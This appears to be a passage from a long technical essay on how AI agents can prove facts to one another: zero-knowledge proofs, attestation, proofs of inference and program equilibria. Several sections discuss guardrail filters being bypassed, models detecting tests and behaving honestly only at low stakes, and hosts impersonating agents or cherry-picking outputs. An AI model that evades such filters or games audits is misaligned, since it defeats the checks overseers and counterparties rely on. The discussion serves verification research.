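With Schnorr's protocol, B can prove that it knows the secret key behind its public key. Take the powers of 2 modulo 23. Since 2¹¹ = 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, the powers repeat after eleven steps, and sums in the exponent work modulo 11. B's secret key is 7. Its public key is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. (Anyone could find the 7 by trial and error here. Real systems use groups so large that nobody knows a feasible way to do it with an ordinary computer.)

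1. B picks a random number, the nonce, which in this case is 5. It sends A the first message, 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
2. A picks a random challenge, 3.
3. B answers with the nonce plus the challenge times the secret: 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which leaves 4 modulo 11.
4. A computes 2⁴ = 16. It also computes 9 × 13³, which leaves 16 modulo 23. The two sides match, so A accepts.

The check works because 9 is 2⁵ and 13 is 2⁷, so 9 × 13³ is 2 raised to the power 5 + 3 × 7, and B's answer is that exponent.

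To see why B must know the secret, suppose that A had sent the challenge 4 after the same first message. B's answer would have been 5 + 4 × 7 = 33, which leaves 0. Raising the challenge by 1 changed the answer from 4 to 0, a difference of −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Anyone who can answer two challenges after the same first message can therefore compute the secret key. Someone who doesn't know it can prepare for only one of the eleven possible challenges, and in a real group the chance of preparing for the right one is negligible. (By the same calculation, B would give away its key if it used one nonce twice.)

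The conversation leaves A with three numbers, 9, 3 and 4, which it could have produced alone. A could pick the challenge 3 and the answer 4, and then solve for the first message that makes the check succeed. That message multiplied by 13³ must leave 16. Since 13³ leaves 12, the only number that works is 9. If A picks the challenge and answer at random, this method yields each triple exactly as often as real conversations do. A therefore learns nothing about the secret from the triple that it could not have worked out from the public key.

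A was convinced because it received the 9 from B before choosing the 3. Nobody else has reason to believe the messages came in that order, so A can't use the record to convince a third party. B may prefer this if it wants to prove the fact to one supplier without enabling that supplier to prove it to others.

The argument assumes that A chooses its challenge at random. In a large group, it doesn't cover an A that calculates the challenge from B's first message. B can remove A's influence by computing the challenge itself, as a hash of the first message, its public key and any text it likes, a method Fiat and Shamir published in the 1980s. B cannot prepare a first message to suit a known challenge, because every change to the message changes the hash. If the hash is 3, then 9 and 4 form a signature on the text. Anyone can check the signature later without talking to B, and A can now pass it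 on.

The data included in the hash determines where the proof is valid. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a system in which one software agent proves to another that an order is within a client's limit. The hash covers a fresh random string from the system, the order's reference and the identities of both agents. When Gopalakrishna attached a valid proof to a different order, the system rejected the proof.

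Proofs that use a hash in this way depend on the hash being as unpredictable as a random challenge. The underlying problem is that a proof with full zero knowledge can't safely be written down like an ordinary mathematical proof. Scientific American's *How ‘effectively zero-knowledge’ proofs could transform cryptography* reports that the computer scientist Rahul Ilango made progress on this problem by slightly relaxing the definition of zero knowledge. The usual definition requires a method for faking the conversation, while Ilango's requires only that standard mathematics be unable to rule out such a method. Under his definition, he built proofs that need no conversation and cannot establish a false statement.

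### Proving that 730 is at least 100

B's reserves call for a statement about a number rather than a key. The usual tool is a Pedersen commitment, a kind of cryptographic commitment that allows arithmetic on the sealed value. It uses a large group and two public elements, g and h, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g equals h. To seal 730, B picks a random number r and computes

C = g⁷³⁰ × hʳ.

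For every possible balance, some r would give the same C, so C reveals nothing about the balance, even to someone with unlimited computing power. To open C as a different number, B would have to work out how h relates to g. The custodian checks that C contains B's true balance and signs C together with the date and B's public key.

A then divides C by g¹⁰⁰. The result, g⁶³⁰ × hʳ, is a sealed 630, though A doesn't know the number. B must now prove that the sealed number is not negative. Exponents in this group wrap around like hours on a clock, so if B held only 60, the difference of −40 would appear as an enormous number, dozens of digits long. B therefore only has to prove that the sealed number is small, for instance that it fits in ten binary digits and so lies between 0 and 1,023.

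In binary, 630 is 1001110110. B seals each of the ten digits separately and chooses the random numbers so that the sealed digits, weighted by 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1, combine into exactly the sealed 630. A can check this without opening anything. B must also show that every sealed digit is a 0 or a 1, since otherwise it could seal −40 as a digit.

A sealed 0 is a power of h. A sealed 1 becomes a power of h once A divides it by g. For each digit, B can therefore run Schnorr's protocol, with h in place of 2, on both the claim that the sealed digit is a power of h and the claim that it is a power of h after division by g. B knows the exponent for the true claim and answers honestly. For the false claim, B picks the challenge and answer first and works backwards to the first message, just as A could have done to fake the record of 9, 3 and 4. The two challenges must add up to a value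 that comes from the hash, so B can choose one of them in advance but not both. This means at least one claim must be true, but A cannot tell which.

Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2017), in *Bulletproofs*, found a much shorter way to prove the same thing. Instead of a separate proof for each digit, a Bulletproof combines them all and needs only about 2 × log₂(n) + 9 group elements and numbers for n digits. Gopalakrishna measured both methods on a single processor core:

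| Method | Binary digits | Size | Time to make | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit by digit | 16 | 14.1 KB | 362 ms | 376 ms |
| Bulletproof | 8 | 480 bytes | 1.9 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Bulletproof | 16 | 544 bytes | 3.3 ms | 0.62 ms |
| Bulletproof | 64 | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.78 ms |

The timing comparison favours Bulletproofs somewhat, because Gopalakrishna wrote the digit-by-digit version in Python, a slow language, and took the Bulletproofs version from an optimised library. The sizes do not depend on the language. *zk-DEAP* (2026) reports the same 480 bytes for eight digits, with 2.24 ms to make the proof and 1.17 ms to check it. For general-purpose proof systems, which can handle far more complicated statements, it reports 1,472 bytes for a zk-SNARK and about 18,300 for a zk-STARK, a type that should withstand quantum computers. On any of these figures, the time and data needed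 to prove that a sealed number is large enough are trivial for any deal worth making.

B should still choose carefully which statement it proves. Using ten binary digits also reveals that the reserves are at most 1,123, since the number left after subtracting 100 is at most 1,023. With 64 digits, the limit is too high to tell A anything. Zero knowledge protects only what the statement leaves out, so A can learn more by asking for several proofs. If B proves whatever it can, and A gets proof of at least 400 and then 700 but not 800, A knows that the balance is between 700 and 800. Ten well-chosen questions would determine any whole number below 1,024. B does better to prove only that it can pay the price under discussion and refuse all other requests, whatever it holds.

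### Hiding the signature as well

B still shows every supplier the same C with the same signature, so they can recognise B. Anonymous credentials solve this by making the signature part of what B proves. B proves that it knows a record with a valid signature from this custodian, that the balance in the record is at least 100, and that it knows the secret key matching the public key in the record. A does not see the record, the signature or B's public key. B uses fresh randomness for each proof, so suppliers cannot link two proofs even with the custodian's help.

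Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption is possible, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP covers any claim that someone could check quickly if they saw the secret data. B's claim qualifies, because anyone who saw the record, the signature and the key could check it instantly. But the general construction was far too slow for everyday use, and for a long time so was every method that worked with ordinary signatures.

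Cryptographers therefore designed special signatures, such as BBS+, that make the proof efficient, but these have been slow to spread. Frigo and shelat (2024), in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, point out that such signatures rest on new cryptographic assumptions and would require issuers to change their systems. *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0* (2026) lists the BBS standards as drafts and notes that the EU has not yet selected a zero-knowledge scheme for its wallet.

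Frigo and shelat instead made the proof fast for ECDSA, a signature scheme that many issuers already use. According to eid-privacy's *Longfellow*, a page about their system, a phone needs about 60 ms to prove that it holds a valid signature and about 1.2 seconds for a complete digital identity document. Checking takes about 0.7 seconds, and the proof is about 300 KB, hundreds of times the size of a Bulletproof. Google released the code in July 2025, mainly with age checks in mind (Stapelberg 2025, *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*). The nonprofit ISRG has written a second version, which a partner plans to build into a wallet for EU users. If someone wrote equivalent software for account statements, a custodian that signs with ECDSA could serve B without changing anything.

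Even a perfect proof does not hide everything. A supplier may recognise B by its network address or by the unusual thing it wants to buy. If only one of the custodian's customers has reserves above a million, a proof of reserves above a million identifies that customer. Gopalakrishna adds that the timing and number of proofs can also reveal information, since a burst of checks on trading limits suggests that someone is trading.

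### Proving what a website sent

All of this requires a custodian willing to sign something, but many banks only show customers their balances on a website. A screenshot is easy to fake. B could also fake a recording of the encrypted connection, because B's software and the bank's server both hold the keys that protect their messages. B could use those keys to write a message that appears to come from the bank.

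TLSNotary, an open-source project, gets around this by never giving B the full set of session keys. In its original mode, A and B jointly act as the customer's software, each with only a share of the keys, so B cannot forge a reply and A cannot read the page. B then chooses which parts to reveal. The bank's server receives an ordinary connection from B, so the bank does not have to cooperate. *TrustedARI* (2026) describes a family of such systems in which the client can also prove a statement about a hidden part of the reply, for example that an age is above 18. In the same way, B could prove that its balance is at least 100.

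Joint computation is slow. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) reports 3.6 to 15.5 seconds for a 2 KB reply, depending on the connection and on whether the software runs in a browser. Much of the delay comes from sending about 30 MB of preparatory data. A newer mode takes one to two seconds. A relays the encrypted traffic between B and the bank and keeps a copy, and B then proves in zero knowledge that the traffic belongs to a genuine session. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) warns that an attacker who controls the network between A and the bank could divert the connection to a fake server, and that the bank may block A's connection if it comes from a data centre. The project recommends the slower mode for financial proofs.

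If A takes part in the session itself, it doesn't need to trust anyone else. If B wants a proof that it can show to many suppliers, a third party called a notary can take A's place and sign the result. *VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes this arrangement for AI agents, with the notary signing a cryptographic commitment to the session so that the agent can later reveal chosen parts. A notary that colludes with B can vouch for a session that never took place, as the TLSNotary project acknowledges, so A has to trust the notary much as it would trust a custodian. The TLSNotary software is also still maturing, and its developer, PSE, scheduled the first production-ready release for the second half of 2026.

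### What proofs of reserves leave out

Cryptocurrency exchanges use many of these methods to show that they could repay their customers, and B and A can learn from their experience. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes the procedure at Binance, Kraken, OKX and Gate.io. The exchange publishes a cryptographic commitment to all its customers' balances, proves that the balances add up to no more than some total, and proves that it owns at least that much.

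An early design uses a Merkle tree in which every node also stores the sum of the balances below it. Suppose an exchange has four customers with balances of 5, 3, 8 and 4. The node above the first pair stores 8, the node above the second pair stores 12, and the root stores 20. The customer with 3 receives the neighbouring 5 and the 12, and checks that they produce the published root when combined with her own balance. She would therefore notice if the exchange had dropped her balance to bring its debts down to 17. But she also learns that some other customer has exactly 5. Binance avoids this with an ordinary Merkle tree and a separate zero-knowledge proof that the balances add up. That proof reportedly takes a 32-core machine about a minute for every 700 customers, or roughly a day for a million.

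To prove its assets, an exchange can publish its wallet addresses or ask an auditor to vouch for them. It can also use a zero-knowledge proof. *Applications Of Zero-Knowledge Proofs On Bitcoin* (2025) presents one that shows someone holds the key to unspent bitcoin worth more than a stated amount, without revealing which coins. No custodian has to sign anything, because the public ledger already records which keys can spend which coins.

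*LPOR* (2026) objects to publishing wallet addresses mainly because proof of assets leaves out debts, and so is weak evidence of solvency. Even with the tree of balances, a missing debt is found only if the customer who is owed it checks. Mohamed and Karame describe how an exchange could exploit this by asking Alice, a large customer, to let it record her balance as zero and not to check. In return, the exchange promises to pay her before the others if money runs short. Alice risks little, since she can check later and claim to be a victim. Mohamed and Karame would require each customer's signature on every change to their balance. Alice would then have to sign the change to zero, and could no longer complain if the exchange kept her money.

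That remedy covers only debts to customers. An exchange may also owe money to a bank, and B may have a loan of 900 due tomorrow that its custodian doesn't know about. To prove it has no such debts, B would have to prove that no lender anywhere has a claim on it, which is as hard as proving it has no larger budget. For a single purchase, A can often ignore this problem as long as it gets paid before the other creditors.

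A party can also use borrowed assets to pass a proof. Exchanges have typically published their proofs about once a month, so an insolvent exchange can borrow what it lacks shortly before the date and return it afterwards. More frequent proofs would make this more expensive, but in most existing designs customers have to check each one. A can make the same trick more expensive for B by asking for a different fact, such as B's lowest balance over the past thirty days. The custodian could seal and sign that figure as easily as today's balance.

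B can also mislead its suppliers without borrowing anything. It can truthfully prove to eight of them that it has at least 100, then order from all eight and owe 800 with 730 in the account. Anonymous credentials make this harder to detect because they are meant to keep suppliers from noticing that they share a buyer. One remedy is for the custodian to put a secret number in B's record. B then has to tag each proof with a hash of that number and the date, and attach a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the hash correctly. Two proofs made on the same day carry the same tag, so suppliers who share their tags can spot the repetition without learning who B is. This gives up some of B's privacy and works only if the suppliers cooperate, so A may prefer to have the money locked until B pays.

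For physical goods, someone has to check that the data match the goods. Bitcoin exists only as entries in a ledger, so a proof about the ledger is a proof about the coins. If A wants to prove that it has a thousand processors in a warehouse, it can prove facts about a signed inventory, but not that the inventory matches what is on the shelves. Bamberger and colleagues stress that every zero-knowledge proof in a legal dispute needs a separate guarantee that the data match the facts, and that the right guarantee depends on the case. For the processors, an inspector might count them and sign the figure, but if the inspector lies, A can still produce a valid zero-knowledge proof based on the false count.

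## How can an agent prove what it runs and what it has done?

B has doubts about A too. A says its machines will run only the program B sends, but that program will handle B's data on hardware that A controls and B cannot see inside. An inspector who counted the processors in A's warehouse still wouldn't know what they were running. But a processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor, can sign a statement about the software in that area. This is called remote attestation.

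### Remote attestation, step by step

The chip holds a secret signing key that the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The steps below follow *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), with a random number added so that A cannot reuse an old answer.

1. B picks a fresh random number and sends it to A along with the data to process.
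2. A's machine loads B's program into the TEE, and the hardware hashes the program's code. This hash is the measurement.
3. The program processes the data, then hashes its input (including the random number) together with its output.
4. The hardware puts the measurement and the program's hash into one document and signs it.
5. B checks the signature. A chain of certificates vouches for the chip's key and ends at a key belonging to the manufacturer or cloud provider, such as Intel or Amazon Web Services (AWS).
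6. B hashes its own copy of the program and compares the result with the measurement. It does the same with the input it sent and the output it received.

Each check rules out a different trick. If A altered the program, even just to make it report a false hash in step 3, the measurement would change. If A ran the right program but changed the output afterwards, the hash of the input and output would not match. A recording of yesterday's answer would lack today's random number, and software that merely imitates a TEE would have no certificate from the manufacturer. (An attacker who extracts the chip's key, however, can attest to anything.)

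If somebody else wrote the program, B needs the published source code and must be able to compile it into exactly the same binary, since a single different byte changes the measurement. The measurement covers only what the hardware loads into the protected area. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that an agent's memory store, its tools and the path to the graphics chip may lie outside that area even when the model runs inside it.

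### A public filter around a private agent

Many developers don't want to publish their agents, because the agents' instructions are trade secrets. Jin and colleagues therefore publish and measure only part of the software. A public wrapper program contains a guardrail, a filter that checks the agent's messages and can block them. The hardware measures the wrapper before the developer loads the private agent into it. Everything the agent reads or sends passes through the wrapper, so a verifier learns that a particular response came through a particular filter without seeing the agent. In a bargain, such a filter might block any statement about B's reserves that contradicts the custodian's signed record.

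They built the system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using AWS's version of a TEE, and tried one filter for unsafe content and another for false claims. Filtering and answering took 25 to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Producing an attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much ($0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104), mainly because all the software had to fit in the TEE's memory, but still less than $5 a day. When they altered a line of the filter's code, a byte of the attestation or the text of the response, verification caught the change in all 210 trials.

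The verifier has to trust AWS to measure the code correctly. The language model, GPT-5.1, ran elsewhere behind an ordinary web interface, so the attestation covered the filter but not the model. The filter also makes mistakes. Llama Guard 3, which Jin and colleagues used to detect unsafe content, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages. Since the filter's code is public, a dishonest developer can search for harmful responses that get past it. If the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the filter, so Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only agents that consist of plain instructions. They warn developers not to claim that an agent is safe just because they can prove a guardrail ran.

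### Logs of what an agent did

A also claims to have delivered on its last fifty contracts. If A wrote and signed the log of those contracts, the signature adds little, because A is the party that might be cheating. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes the same point about receipts from AI companies. Receipts signed by customers are better evidence, but A can leave out the customers it disappointed. Leaving them out would be harder if A and the customer both signed each contract at the start, and if every entry included the hash of the one before. A missing entry in the middle would then break the chain. A could still cut off the latest entries, or keep a second log under another key.

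AI agents pose a further problem because whoever hosts one can rewrite its messages or send others in its name. *VET Your Agent* cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain. It proposes an Agent Identity Document that lists the model the agent consults, the tools it uses and how to verify each of them. The hash of this document is the agent's ID. Each output also comes with an execution trace, which records the model replies and tool calls that led to it and includes a proof for every step. The verifier checks each proof and checks that the steps fit together.

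An agent can prove its calls to a commercial model with notarised web sessions, the same method B could use to prove its bank balance. For public data such as market prices, a relay inside a TEE is faster. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a reply took 1.80 seconds without proof, 1.97 through the relay and 2.46 with a notary. By the 32nd message of a conversation, a notarised reply took 6.6 seconds, because the agent resends the whole conversation each time and the notary's work grows with its length. The size of the model made little difference. A demonstration agent that traded cryptocurrency needed 5.8 seconds for each notarised decision, which is fast enough for most negotiations.

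These traces show that a reply came from the model provider's server, but not which model the provider ran. *VET Your Agent* also concedes that a host can delay outputs, pass off old ones as new, or choose which ones to reveal. The last matters a great deal in bargaining, because a host could have the model write ten counteroffers and send only the one it likes best, with a genuine trace.

### Proving that a model produced an answer

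A provider that charges for an expensive model can save money by running a cheaper one. The provider can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. With each response, it then proves that these weights produce the output from the prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the weights remain secret.

Such a proof is useful only if checking it takes far less work than running the model. Most of the work in running a model is multiplying matrices, and a verifier can check a product without recomputing it. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives a matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 10. Multiplying the second matrix by (3, 10) gives (75, 101), and multiplying the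 first matrix by that gives (277, 629). The claimed product times (3, 10) is also (277, 629), so the claim passes. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 639, and the claim would have failed. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this check takes 75 million multiplications, while the usual way of computing the product takes 125 billion. With sumcheck, a more elaborate protocol that also relies on random challenges, the verifier doesn't even have to read the matrices.

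The proof needs exact arithmetic, but models normally run on rounded numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of the additions. Current systems therefore prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the whole-number version of the open model Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider that wants to prove its answers has to serve the whole-number version instead of the original.

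The time needed to prove inference has fallen quickly. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In December 2025 *VET Your Agent* estimated the overhead of proofs of inference at 100 to 10,000 times inference itself. By November 2026 Solberg could prove 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics chip, for about 6.4 cents. Proving the tokens took 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. The proof is about 140 MB, takes 19 seconds to check and isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

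Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve in the same month. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are only about 19 MB. Solberg describes a test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. One chip proved about 111 tokens per second. Song puts the time per chip at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text. By default, FlashProve checks only the one token that the model ranks as most likely to come next. It doesn't check the random choice that chatbots commonly make among likely words. A reply that someone has cut short also passes, which could matter if the missing part contained the conditions of an offer.

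Song would instead let the provider run its model as usual and check random samples of the computation afterwards. If half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss the errors is only 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have less than one chance in a trillion of ever succeeding. But with these settings, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering the tolerated share of errors to a tenth raises the number of checks from 105 to 691. Sampling works well against a provider that switches to a cheaper model, since the switch affects the whole computation, but it is little use in a negotiation, where changing one token can turn a price of 100 into 190.

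The measured costs differ by more than an order of magnitude:

| Evidence | What it shows | Time compared with no proof | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | This program produced this output | 1.25 to 1.4 times | The chip maker or cloud provider |
| Notarised log | This server sent these replies | 1.2 to 1.8 times at first, 1.9 to 7.9 times by the 32nd message | The notary and the server's operator |
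| Proof of inference | These weights turn this prompt into this output | 41 to 50 times with public weights, 71 to 93 times with hidden ones | Nobody, if the cryptography and its software are sound |

A fifty-fold overhead would be prohibitive for most agents if it applied to every message, but it may be acceptable if the other side wants proof of only one, such as the final offer.

### What a fingerprint leaves out

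Even if B proves beyond doubt that it runs the model with a certain hash, A still doesn't know whether that model pays its debts. Cryptographers design hashes to reveal nothing useful about the data behind them, so the hash of the weights of a model that cheats looks like any other. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, even if the model behaves exactly as before.

The hash helps if A already knows something about the model. If B runs a public model, A can download and test it, or recall how it behaved in earlier deals. But B's private instructions can make the same model honest in one deal and deceitful in the next. Song's scheme therefore commits the provider to its hidden prompts as well as its weights. A can then check whether B's instructions are the same as last time, but can't see what they are.

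A can learn what a short program will do by reading its code. If twenty published lines release a payment whenever a delivery receipt arrives, A can read them, check the measurement to confirm that they are what is running, and know what will happen when it delivers. Nobody can read a neural network's weights in this way.

### Checking code that stays secret

B may also be unwilling to show its code to A, because it could reveal the worst price B will accept or when B gives in to threats. One proposed solution uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. B encrypts its source code and sends it to A, which runs a checking program on it. The program outputs 1 if the code is trustworthy and 0 if it isn't, and signs the answer with A's key. The result is also encrypted, so A can't read it and sends it to B. B decrypts it, checks that it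 contains only one digit and a signature, and sends it back. B can't change a 0 to a 1, because it can't forge A's signature.

A fresh random number in the signed answer would keep B from reusing an old 1. B faces more risks because it never learns which program A ran. The digit might reveal something else, such as whether B would pay 115 for the capacity. A could also hide more information in the signature, because many signature schemes use a random number that the signer chooses, and A's program could choose one that encodes parts of B's code. B could prevent that by insisting on a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. A needs some assurance that B actually runs the code it sent. According to Forough and colleagues, cryptographic methods of this kind multiply the resources a computation needs by 100 to 10,000.

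A TEE would take less computation and would solve B's main problem. The two sides agree on a published checking program, B loads its code into the TEE alongside that program, and only the verdict comes out. B can tell from the measurement which program examined its code. But both sides have to trust the chip maker. With either method, someone first has to write a program that can tell whether an agent is trustworthy.

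### Could one AI understand another?

Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that even very capable agents could prove such things to one another. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced AIs would have elegant designs, so that a peer could read another's code and see what it would do. Today's systems instead emerge from large-scale training, and Leskelä thinks their successors may be as messy and opaque as brains. Intelligence may not help much. Humans, with about 86 billion neurons each, still mostly fail to understand the 302-neuron nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* after years of effort. AIs from different developers may also differ from each other much more than people do. People share an evolutionary history that adapted them to cooperate, so they could be better than AIs at showing one another that they are honest.

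Leskelä suggests that agents might redesign themselves to be easier to understand, because an agent that can prove its intentions gets more deals. If so, early AIs would find it hard to trust one another and later ones would find it easier. But an agent could set up a betrayal in its environment before the redesign, and inspecting its new, transparent mind would not reveal it. Leskelä also considers dividing an agent into small, comprehensible modules, which has a similar weakness because a dishonest agent can use an honest module for dishonest purposes.

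Her most ambitious proposal is for several agents to pool their resources and build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them has. The arbitrator would examine an agent and report whether that agent intends to keep a promise, but it would not have to punish anyone. It would resemble the custodian, except that it would vouch for intentions instead of reserves. Because the agents would watch each other build it, none of them could secretly rig it.

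Leskelä acknowledges that the arbitrator, however powerful, might be unable to read intentions from an agent's internal structure, and would have to rely partly on the agent's origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The arbitrator would also have to keep growing as the agents improved, and the deals it made possible would have to be valuable enough to justify the resources it used. It might need those resources only temporarily, if early agreements led to lasting cooperation. Using existing trust would take fewer resources. Two agents that cannot assess each other may both have good relations with a third, which shares modules with one and a long history with the other.

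Building the arbitrator together protects the agents from sabotage by one of them, but not from a mistake they all make. They would have to trust the judgement of a system more capable than themselves, even though they built it because they couldn't understand even their equals.

### Running the tests inside a TEE

Testing an agent's behaviour may be more realistic than trying to determine what it is thinking. Jin and colleagues describe earlier work by Schnabl and colleagues on "attestable audits", which let users verify that the model they are talking to has passed a safety audit. In such a scheme, the TEE loads the model, the tests and a scoring program, then signs a document containing the hashes of all three and the score. B can later use remote attestation to show that it runs the model with that hash. A then knows how this exact model scored without seeing the weights or trusting a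 human auditor.

A wouldn't need to be nearly certain that B will pay. A spends 80 on what it sells for 100, so it breaks even if B pays 80% of the time. Suppose the model pays in all 14 tests that simulate deals like this one. A model that defaulted a fifth of the time would do that only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). Even a small number of tests is therefore good evidence if they resemble the real deal closely enough.

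That condition is hard to meet. If B's developer knows the tests, it can train a model to pass them. The TEE can prevent this by keeping the test questions secret from B, just as it keeps the weights secret from A. But a capable model may still notice that a debt is only simulated. In a related point about reputation, Leskelä argues that an agent has good reason to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever it plans to do once they are high.

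Interpretability tools, which are meant to reveal what a network's internal activity means, might detect that a model is treating a deal as a test or planning to default. A could run them on B's weights inside a TEE without seeing them. The signed result would show that the tool ran and what it found, but the finding would be no more accurate than the tool.

Even so, Leskelä's comparison with the worm seems too pessimistic for this setting. Someone who has a model's weights can run thousands of exact copies, record every internal value and change one detail of the situation at a time, which no biologist can do with a worm. A TEE makes this possible between parties that would never give each other their weights. For small deals that resemble many earlier ones, the results could well be enough for A to go ahead. They would be much less convincing for a single deal worth more than all the earlier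 ones together, because no test can reproduce what B would gain by cheating. In that case, A might do better to ask B to hand control of the money to a program short enough to read.

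## Can a proof made today bind an agent tomorrow?

B can now prove that it has at least 100, and perhaps also which model it runs. But it can still spend the money before A delivers, and once A has delivered, B still gains more by refusing to pay.

The simplest remedy is to take that decision away from B. B hands 100 to a short published program, which pays A if proof of delivery arrives by Friday and otherwise returns the money to B. A reads the program, uses remote attestation to check that it is running and holds the 100, and only then starts work. This is escrow, with a program in place of the traditional lawyer or bank.

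With 100 in escrow, A doesn't need to know whether B is honest or what it does with the other 630. B also can't use the same reserves to reassure eight suppliers, because after putting 100 in escrow for each of seven, it doesn't have enough left for the eighth, which will find nothing set aside. But B can't use the 100 until the deal is done.

### From proof of funds to proof of delivery

Escrow settles whether A will get paid for delivering, but A and B can still disagree about whether A delivered. If the program pays as soon as A reports delivery, A can collect 100 without spending 80 on the work. If it pays only after B confirms, B can use the capacity, deny having received it and get its money back. The program therefore needs evidence that neither A nor B can fake.

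For a parcel, a carrier's signed receipt might be enough to prove delivery. For computing, A's chip can sign a statement that it ran B's program on B's data and produced a particular output. A might still collect the money and withhold the output, so A should have to send both the output and the signed statement to the escrow program. The escrow program checks the signature, then releases the output to B and the money to A. It would also have to run in a TEE to keep the output secret until then. If B's program contains a mistake, A still gets paid for a useless result, which seems fair, since A only promised to run it. A commissioned report would be harder, because no chip can sign a statement that a report is any good.

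### Programs that read each other

The escrow program works because A can read it and because it controls the money. Game theorists have studied what would happen if entire agents were programs that others could read. Their standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
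| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

The numbers are the player's own payoffs. Adding 5 to each gives the payoffs in Farrell and Rabin's joint project. As in that game, two self-interested players who meet only once both defect, and here they get 1 each.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of IsMeBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, even though they play only once and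 nobody punishes defection afterwards. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces discussion of such programs back to McAfee in 1984 and Rubinstein in 1998.

IsMeBot is brittle. If one player adds a comment that doesn't change what the program does, the two versions defect against each other. Two companies that wrote their agents separately would never match by chance, so they would have to agree to use exactly the same code.

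*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. A program called a FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is "both FairBots cooperate." If it is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. The FairBots then find that proof and cooperate. This works even if the two programs are worded differently, and a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Critch proved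 a version of Löb's theorem for programs that can search only through proofs of limited length, as any real program must.

Proofs about a large neural network are out of reach for now, so a design by Caspar Oesterheld, described in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), may be more practical. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what that program does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends as soon as one program cooperates without simulating. If ε is 0.1, that takes about ten runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so the one simulating it does too, and so on back to the start. A program that always defects against this one would get 3 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

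The simulated program doesn't have to be interpretable, but its owner has to let the other side run it, and it must not be able to distinguish a simulation from the real game. The method also works less well with three players, because each program has two others to simulate. With ε at 0.1, every simulation starts 1.8 more on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow exponentially.

All these designs assume that the program a counterparty examines is the one that will make the decision. Remote attestation can establish this for a program in a TEE. But if B's decisions come from a neural network, A would still have to simulate the network or prove things about it, and checking B's actions may be easier.

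### A contract that checks every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that enforces an agreement without anyone having to understand the agent. The agent runs inside an "Airlock", a sealed environment whose software is public. Both parties verify the Airlock by remote attestation before they sign. It holds whatever they entrust to it, such as money or documents. The agent can act on the outside world only through a list of tools, and the Airlock runs a tool only if the agent supplies a proof that doing so respects the contract.

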